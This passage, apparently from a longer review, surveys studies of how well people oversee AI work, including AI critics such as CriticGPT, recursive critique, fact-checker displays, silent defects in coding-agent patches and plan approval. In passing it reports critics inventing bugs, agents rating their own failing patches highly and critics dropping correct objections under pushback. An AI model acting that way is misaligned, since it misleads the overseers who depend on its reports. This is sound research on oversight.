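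No study has directly tested the bare label "checked" either, at least none that reports how often people accept right and wrong answers with and without it. Several studies come close. In one, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight people discussed how they interpret a chatbot's stated confidence. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". People who read this into a statement of confidence would probably read it into the word "checked" too.

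Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without various signs of confidence or sources. These signs slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That is mildly reassuring, but an agent's user often has to act before learning whether an answer is right.

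Other studies found that signs of checking raise trust even when little checking has been done. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who looked at the citations trusted the answers less, so citations seem to have raised trust most when people didn't look at them. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), designers reported more trust in a tool with a "double check" feature, but the tool also showed sources and let them compare results, so the feature's own effect is unknown.

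A false sign of effort doesn't always help, though. In one of their experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason showed people who had low trust in the AI the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although the AI did no extra thinking. The message didn't improve people's decisions or their use of the AI's advice.

A label is also only as reliable as the check behind it. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes a tool that marks claims in news articles as verified or misleading. It did well on true claims, but it correctly marked only 12 of 29 misleading ones and called most of the others verified. A reader who trusted the "verified" labels would have accepted more than half of the misleading claims. The tool's users recognised 15 of the 29.

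Labels from people can lose their value too. Students in *Verified, not generated* (2026) trusted AI-written study material when it was labelled as checked by a tutor they knew. The paper warns that such a label can stay in place after the checking has become cursory, for example because the material has grown faster than the time for reviewing it. It recommends recording who checked what, and when.

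## Do AI critics help the people who judge AI work?

Most people in the experiments so far were users deciding what to do with an answer. AI companies also pay contractors to rate their models' answers, then train the models to give answers that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater who misses the slow-payment bug and gives the patch a high score may do more harm than a programmer who accepts the patch, because the training then rewards similar patches.

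An AI critic is a model that writes objections to AI work for a person to read. The person decides which objections are valid, so a critic that invents some faults can still be useful if the person rejects them. Testing whether this works requires comparing the pair with the person alone and with the critic alone, because the person's time is wasted if the critic does just as well without them.

### Flaws in summaries

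Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) had raters list every flaw they could find in short summaries of long passages. Some raters worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model and could click to copy any of them into their own list.

Raters with the model's help listed about 50% more flaws than unaided raters. They copied most of the flaws on their lists from the model and edited only 15% of the ones they copied. They copied about as many flaws as an unaided rater listed in total, so they must have contributed only about half as many of their own. That needn't mean they read less carefully, since they had no reason to write down a flaw that was already on the list.

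A longer list of criticisms doesn't help if the added ones are wrong. To check whether they were right, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. The same people later judged the criticisms that raters made of the summaries.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
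| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The model's help clearly made raters more likely to find the planted flaw. Raters also made more criticisms overall, and because the share that were valid hardly changed, invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The experiment had no summaries known to be flawless, so it can't show how often the help led raters to mark down a good one. Raters with help found fault with 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Some of that drop was probably deserved, but nobody knows how much.

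Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to recognize a flawed answer with their ability to point out the flaw. The models seemed to detect more flaws than they could describe, and the gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. A critic that raises no objection may therefore still have some internal sign that the work is bad.

### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to comment on Python code that ChatGPT had written. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, which made it easy to tell whether a criticism had found the bug. The contractors also tested their bugs against an earlier critic, looking for ones it missed at least a third of the time.

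The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT because it had trained on bugs of this kind, but ordinary ChatGPT also beat the reviewers. On code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a person's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers fell behind mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the software libraries in the code.

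However, CriticGPT complained about nonexistent bugs and trivial matters much more often than people did. To see whether a person could correct for this, the researchers gave some reviewers a form with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. These reviewers were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and much more thorough than people alone. They raised fewer false or trivial objections than CriticGPT alone, but more than people alone.

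The reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they mostly filtered what it wrote. This makes sense, because a reader who sees an objection knows where to look.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that reviewers with CriticGPT's help outperformed reviewers without it 60% of the time. This is a modest gain, since the figure would have been 50% if the help had made no difference. OpenAI also said it was starting to build similar critics into its own rating work.

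CriticGPT could be more or less suspicious, much like the reviewers under adversarial instructions. It produced 28 candidate reviews of each program, and the system picked the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus led to longer reviews that listed more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which bonus size would be best for training a model. Adding a person worked better than changing the bonus. At the same level of thoroughness, pairs of a person and CriticGPT raised fewer false objections than CriticGPT alone, which is the study's best evidence that the person contributed something.

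The main tests all used code with a known bug, so they don't show how often CriticGPT would lead a rater to reject good code. In a test that comes a little closer, the researchers ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critic, second raters gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

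The gap between 24% and 6% overstates the critic's effect on raters. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, which were probably worse than average, and a rater who has just read an objection may be easier to convince that something is wrong. The 24% figure also means that about three quarters of the objections didn't persuade the second rater that the answer had a serious problem.

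The programs were also short, and CriticGPT reviewed each one by itself. A bug like the double charge depends on how the shop's code and the payment service interact, so there may be no single passage that a critic could quote to show it.

### Criticism of the criticism

If raters can't judge a difficult answer, they may not be able to judge a criticism of it either. One proposal is to have models debate, with each arguing for a different answer before a human judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and reports that debate has helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but has made little difference otherwise.

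Another proposal is to have someone criticise the criticism. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments instead of checking every detail. They first tested the idea without AI, using 32 annotators with university degrees and five sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions. Some annotators answered a question alone. Critics read two people's answers and working, then chose an answer. Critics of critics read those answers and two such criticisms before choosing.

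| Exam | Answering alone | Critic | Critic of critics | Majority vote, same effort | Minutes, alone | Minutes, critic of critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 17.8 | 10.3 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 16.7 | 15.0 |
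| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 16.3 | 12.6 |

Accuracy rose at each level, and the last person usually needed less time. But a critic of critics builds on the work of four other people, two who answered and two who criticised, so they should be compared with a majority vote among five people who each answered alone. Against that vote, their lead falls to between 2 and 9 points, or one to six questions out of 64. Against a vote among ordinary critics with similar total effort, it falls to between 0 and 4 points. The times in the table also exclude the time spent by the other four people.

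Wen and colleagues tried a third layer of criticism on two of the exams, and it produced four more right answers in English and two more in mathematics. The results are in the direction they hoped for, but most of the improvement comes from having several people work on the question.

They then had people judge an AI's work. Two Qwen2.5 models, a small one with 7 billion parameters and a larger one with 72 billion, answered harder exam questions, criticised the answers and criticised the criticisms. These are the shares of questions that people got right:

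| Exam and model | People alone | With the AI's answers | And its criticisms | And criticisms of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

By far the largest gain came from seeing the AI's answers. The models were better than the annotators at most of the tasks, so people could have gained a lot just by copying, but they did slightly better than that. In mathematics, the larger model's answers were right 63.3% of the time, and people who read them reached 68.8%. The criticisms then added between one and five right answers out of 64, and the next layer of criticism removed between one and three. Changes of that size could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that adding more layers of criticism lets people oversee a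 stronger model.

These are also overall accuracies, which mix accepting more right answers with catching more wrong ones.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

The study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind did separate the two. Its raters checked whether single sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Its confidence score was based on how often it reached the same verdict in up to 50 attempts.

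The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences and individual raters on 75.1%, so there was little reason to ask a person about most sentences. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better. To find out what kind of help improved people's judgement on those sentences, the researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people from an online panel. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different part of the fact-checker's output.

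| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the fact-checker's own accuracy.)

When people saw only the quotations, they judged more sentences correctly if the fact-checker was right, and no fewer if it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict improved their accuracy further when it was right but reduced it sharply when it was wrong. Both effects were statistically clear, and they nearly cancelled each other out.

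Because each sentence was either accurate or not, people's agreement with the fact-checker can also be calculated, even when they didn't see its verdict. Without help, they agreed with 71% of its right verdicts and about 39% of its wrong ones, so discrimination was about 33 points. It was about 43 points when they saw quotations and about 31 when they saw everything. The reasoning and verdict made people agree more often but didn't make them better at telling when to agree. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links beside chatbot answers had a similar advantage over explanations.

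The other displays roughly followed the same pattern. A verdict with a confidence score also made people's judgments significantly worse when the fact-checker was wrong. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also seemed to do some harm, but the differences were not significant. Search results without selected quotations made no difference either way.

One group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This display resembles the two-sided explanations that may have helped lay users judge exam answers, but here it didn't help people when the fact-checker was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored it, since it was twice as long as any other display, and the model hadn't been trained to argue for both sides.

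Every display came with warnings that the information could be misleading, so warnings evidently aren't enough. Offering accurate raters a bonus as large as their hourly pay didn't solve the problem either. People who saw the reasoning and verdict were still much worse on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong.

The quotations may have helped even if people didn't weigh them carefully. The fact-checker may have gathered good evidence about a sentence and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In that case, people who saw the full output had the same sound information as people who saw only the quotations, plus a mistake. For the double-charge patch, the equivalent of the quotations would be the payment log and the agent's test results, without its claim that double clicks were the cause. A rater might notice from these that some of the second charges came 30 seconds after the first.

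The benefit also disappeared in a later round, when people from the same panel had more practice. Those without help judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, which included a confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. An interface that helps new raters may therefore make experienced raters less accurate.

These results cover only sentences on which the fact-checker had little confidence. Where it is nearly always right, raters become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often, and leaving those sentences to the AI worked best. When the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and groups of raters with quotations decided the rest by majority vote, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. The 62% cut-off was chosen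 on the same sentences, so these gains may be slightly too large.

### When the help is an answer

Shi and colleagues ran the broadest test of help for people in this role, collecting 35,613 judgements from their 416 raters on 3,957 questions. The help was either candidate answers or partly completed subtasks, so the study doesn't test critics. Overall accuracy barely changed with either kind of help, but accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell by 14 to 16 points.

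The two results are compatible because the raters also improved where the model was right. Seeing candidate answers raised their accuracy on those questions by 7.3 points. The model in that comparison, one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, was right on 653 questions in every 1,000. Raters therefore answered about 48 more of those correctly, and about 56 fewer of the 347 that the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy changed little, but they became much worse at catching the model's mistakes.

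One set of questions asked whether an agent's detailed plan was safe. Raters judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly without help, 81.2% when they saw candidate answers and 84.9% when they saw subtasks. On safe plans, their accuracy rose with help. The help seems to have made raters more willing to call a plan safe, and for an overseer, wrongly approving a plan is a more dangerous mistake than wrongly rejecting one.

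The designers had tried to prevent this kind of deference. Raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, but not the model's confidence or preference. Even so, when the model's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, few people picked the right one. Among those who chose from the list, 11% did so on questions about deceptive models and 16% on questions about values, whereas choosing at random would have given at least 33%. Since people couldn't see the model's ranking, the wrong answer or the reason for it must have looked more convincing.

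The model was supposed to fill in the subtasks where its confidence was high and leave the rest to the rater. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Raters therefore mostly checked the model's answers instead of supplying missing ones.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, and the wrong answers in their analysis aren't always the ones raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped a rater. This may explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one of those sets. But on a set about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

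The loss matters because, on 12.7% of all questions, people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong. Always knowing which to believe would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Each model's errors also overlapped more with the other model's than with people's. A person is therefore a more independent reviewer than a second model, at least before reading the first model's answer.

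*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from some of the same researchers, found less harm. People answered the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. So people improved mainly by adopting right answers, but this time they didn't do worse where the suggestions were wrong. The comparison used fewer than 200 questions.

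### One hour to find 36 errors

An agent that works for days can produce more than anyone could read, and a critic's list of objections may not be enough for a person to judge the work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out long data analyses and saves a record of every step. A separate audit agent can read that record and answer a scientist's questions about it, such as where a number in the final report came from.

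To test whether this helps people find mistakes, they took a paper that the system's agents had written about predicting the effects of protein mutations, and changed it in 36 places so that it misreported the work. They left out candidate errors that were too obvious or nearly impossible to find. Eight machine-learning researchers then reviewed the paper for an hour. Four had the paper and the code, and weren't allowed to use AI. The other four also had the record and the audit agent.

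| | Paper and code | With the record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person, of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is very large for such a small experiment. The group without the audit agent found one planted error in total. A much larger share of the other group's reports matched planted errors, which general suspicion alone wouldn't explain. The reports that didn't match weren't necessarily false alarms, since a paper by AI agents probably has some mistakes that nobody planted.

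Even with the audit agent, people found only about a tenth of the planted errors. Someone who trusted the paper because a researcher had audited it for an hour would be overlooking more than 30 planted errors that remained.

Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary. One group had both the saved record and an AI to search it, and the other had neither, so the effects of the record and the AI can't be separated. Some of the planted errors misreported the agents' logs, which the group without the record couldn't look up. A third group with the code and an ordinary AI assistant, the help most reviewers would have in practice, would have shown how much the record contributed.

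It is also unclear how much the people contributed. In another experiment, Queen and colleagues had an AI auditor working alone check 50 claims from a report on a different project, 25 of which they had falsified. On a scale where 1 means flagging every false claim and no true ones, it scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 without it. Checking a list of claims is easier than finding errors in a full paper, but the higher score suggests that the auditor might have found many of the 36 errors without a person directing it.

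Participants did sometimes correct the auditor. In one session, it reported a numerical error in the paper, and the participant pointed to a figure that supported the original number. The auditor then identified its mistake, a confusion of two quantities, and withdrew the objection. CriticGPT's reviewers similarly deleted bugs it had invented. But agents also withdraw correct objections when someone pushes back, as the critic did in some of Qiu and Gill's reviews, so withdrawn objections are also worth checking against the record.

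## Do people learn when to check an agent's work?

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result. In the shop's case, it might post a plan (find the code that sends the charge, block repeated clicks, run the tests), then open and edit files and run the tests, keeping a log. The programmer reads the plan, glances at the log and sees that every test passed. The programmer has more chances to step in than with a single answer, but also far more to read, and so has to decide when a closer look is worth the time.

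A failed test makes that decision easy. But if no test covers slow payments, the plan, the log and the test results look the same as they would if the patch were right.

### When the tests pass

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people catch errors that give no outward sign. Their 36 participants, mostly intermediate programmers, completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the automatic tests on two others, and had a silent defect on the remaining two, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

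In one task, the code had to calculate what each member owed from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't either. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the code would report the full charge instead of zero. Someone could also find the fault by reading the code closely.

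The tasks came in two rounds of three. The researchers traced how far people got on the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome:

| What people did | All 71 tasks | First round, 36 tasks | Second round, 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic tests | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
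| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

People left 43 of the 71 defects in place, though they nearly always did some extra checking. In about two thirds of those failures, they never tested a specific requirement, and either relied on the automatic tests alone or made only general checks. One participant ran the test cases and the automatic tests, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In five more tasks, people investigated the wrong risk. In another five they misread evidence that revealed the defect, and in four they saw the defect but failed to repair it.

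General checks included rerunning an old example and asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. The paper doesn't count the two separately. In 23 tasks, people went no further than general checks, and the defect remained in at least 22 of them. This is unsurprising given how highly agents rate their own failing patches. Other participants had the agent write new tests, which is more promising, but only if the person notices what those tests leave out. One participant saw that the supplied example never mixed capital and lowercase letters, wrote a test that did, and found that the code failed it.

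The overall catch rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. Only one person in 12 fixed that defect.

### Confidence and experience

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they had missed or failed to fix the defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so it was a poor guide to whether they had fixed it.

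Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for the others. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. They gave these ratings afterwards, though, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough. People also spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into repairing it.

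Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, so people who often use agents don't seem to have learned from that experience how to check the agents' work.

Seeing their mistakes may have taught participants more. After the first round, they were shown how their three solutions had performed, and in the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Everyone saw their results, so there is no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Expecting a trap is also sensible when the agent's first attempt is wrong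 on four tasks out of six, but it would waste effort with an agent that is nearly always right. Participants' confidence was no better matched to their success in the second round than in the first.

### After a visible failure

A failed test might remind people that the agent can be wrong and lead them to check its next piece of work more carefully. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests, but does not establish, that a single success undoes the effect of the failure.

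The evidence for this is thin. Only six people contributed those 11 tasks. People fixed about 39% of all silent defects, whether or not they had already met a visible failure in that round, so the 12 of 24 is only slightly better than usual. Nearly all of the contrast comes from the very low second figure. The difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive, which seems right.

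### Approving a plan

A plan gives people a chance to stop a mistake before the agent acts on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people use that chance. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a flight and planning a trip. The study varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan, and whether they could approve or change each action or only watch as the agent carried out the plan. Three of the six plans had flaws.

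People could hardly tell sound plans from flawed ones. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% said they trusted the sound plans, and about the same share trusted the flawed ones. Editing didn't help. In every group, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, which is what someone who trusted every plan would have scored.

The clearest case is a request to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent put both transactions in one step of its plan, but it could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one out. The tutorial had explained this limit, but 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan still trusted it. Of those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% ended up with the right result. One participant wrote of the plans, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

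For the other plans, it is less clear that trust was a mistake. Participants had to say whether the plan could produce a correct outcome, but the researchers scored their answers by the quality of the plan. A plan for repaying a credit card counted as flawed, but it still led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. The plan for the trip was perfect, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and it got the trip right only 6% of the time.

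Stepping in had mixed effects on the work. People who could change the agent's actions, but not its plan, got the trip right 23% of the time, and they were no better than others at saying whether it had come out right. Editing improved the currency plan a little but made good plans worse, which is the false rejection problem again with a person as the reviewer. The agent set a pair of alarms correctly 89% to 95% of the time from its original plan, but only 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit that plan first.

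Taking part also took more effort and made people less confident, but it didn't make them better judges. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and a newer model would make fewer of these errors. The finding about readers still applies, because a tidy list of steps that covers the whole request looks convincing whether or not it will work. Readers may also like plans, as the votes in the experiment by Lim and colleagues hinted.

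### Questions before approval

An interface could make people think about a plan before they approve it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this in a study of 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing or irrelevant step, that also appeared in the matching draft.

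One group had to pick a step and say what the AI was assuming there, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. Another had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, which the researchers used to measure overreliance.

Overreliance was lowest among people asked about assumptions and highest among people asked what would happen if a step failed. The paper concludes that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance, but the only significant difference was between those two groups. Neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so it isn't clear that asking about assumptions works better than asking nothing.

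A further analysis, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the simple averages on two points. In the averages, feedback was more accurate with the question about assumptions than with no question, and people did worse on the tasks with errors. The further analysis found the opposite in both cases. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had accidentally treated inaccurate feedback as accurate, but the paper doesn't address this possibility. Until this is resolved, the evidence for the question is weak.

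People rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, although the pair didn't significantly reduce overreliance. The question about assumptions also made people more likely to revise their view of whether the draft was ready, though these revisions weren't necessarily improvements.

In separate interviews with 12 people, the researchers saw how the question can help. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source material. A similar question about the double-charge patch ("What does this step assume about why customers are charged twice?") would direct the programmer to its weak spot. In the experiment, however, GPT-4o wrote the list of possible assumptions. An agent that hadn't thought of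 slow payments might well leave them off its list, and the programmer would then have to think of them unaided.

### Learning from an assistant's record

People may not need to inspect each piece of work if they can learn how far to trust a particular assistant. Jones and colleagues tested this by varying the assistant's track record. Each student had four conversations about science and logic questions with an AI that argued for the right answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). In a fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the student's own answer.

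In two experiments, the last question was one the student had been very unsure about, and the AI was right about half the time. In a later experiment, it was the question the student had been most sure of and had answered correctly, so the AI was always wrong. Some students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table shows how often students accepted the AI's answer in the final disagreement.

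| Final question | Correct answers shown? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers came to rely less on the unhelpful assistant. Students who had only the conversation to judge by were about as easily persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right four times.

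Even with feedback, students who were unsure sided with the unhelpful assistant in 61% of the final disagreements. The researchers estimated that about 40% of them would have changed their answers anyway. But these students knew that the assistant was bad. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how often it was wrong at 5.6 and how likely they were to follow its advice in real life at 2.5. Many still followed its advice, so their reliance on it did not match their stated trust.

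Feedback also has a drawback. Students who had seen the helpful assistant be right four times gave up a correct answer they were sure of in 67% of cases, compared with 38% for students who had the same assistant but no feedback. The paper doesn't test that difference separately, though it shows that feedback widened the gap between helpful and unhelpful assistants. The students learned how much to trust the assistant in general, which didn't help them spot when a good assistant was wrong. Fifty sound patches from an agent likewise give a programmer reason to trust it but little help in spotting a faulty one.

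People also seem to start out trusting AI. In a fourth experiment, in which everyone got feedback, participants sided with GPT-5 in 83% of first disagreements and with human advisers in 50%. After GPT-5 had given four right answers, they sided with it 90% of the time. That rise was not significant, although a comparison that kept the share of true claims equal found a larger one, from 74%. After a mixed record, they sided with GPT-5 only 55% of the time. So feedback worked mainly by lowering trust that started high.

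The students found out within moments whether the assistant had been right. A programmer may not hear about slow payments until customers complain weeks later, and by then the agent may have written many more patches. Meanwhile, each patch that passes its tests looks like another success on the agent's record, even if it has a hidden defect.

### When users question answers in real conversations

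Participants in experiments may check more or less than they would at home. Biswas and Lin (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message from two public collections of real conversations. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to something that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies into accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") and challenging it ("The notice says Monday").

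Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. In a tenth of the conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, users questioned at least seven answers out of ten. This group included 14% of the conversations about technical help but only 5% of those about writing.

The wording of an answer only weakly predicted the user's reply. Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer if it expressed uncertainty. In technical conversations, they checked such answers slightly more often but challenged them less. When people were looking for information, they responded to visible reasoning with challenges more than with checks, but across one whole collection the opposite was true. Features of the answer predicted the reply with a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The topic, type of request and position in the conversation predicted it slightly better,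 at 0.59.

The answers often gave users little help in checking them. Nearly a third seemed to appeal to research, experts or official reports, but only 1.3% contained a web address. In these records, users usually checked an answer by questioning the same AI that gave it, which meant asking it to review its own work.

If doubting one answer makes users more alert to the next, the effect seems to be small. In the records, users were about 25 percentage points more likely to question an answer when they had questioned the previous one, but most of that gap exists because some conversations contain a lot of questioning throughout. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the estimates ranged from 3 points less questioning to 8 points more, depending on the method.

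These are mostly chats rather than long agent tasks, and one of the collections consists of conversations that people chose to share. The records also leave out whatever users did elsewhere, so someone who ran the code and found that it worked counts as accepting the answer, as does someone who never checked. The most important limitation is that nobody established which answers were right. The 28.7% could come from people who mostly question wrong answers, or from people who question right and wrong answers equally often.
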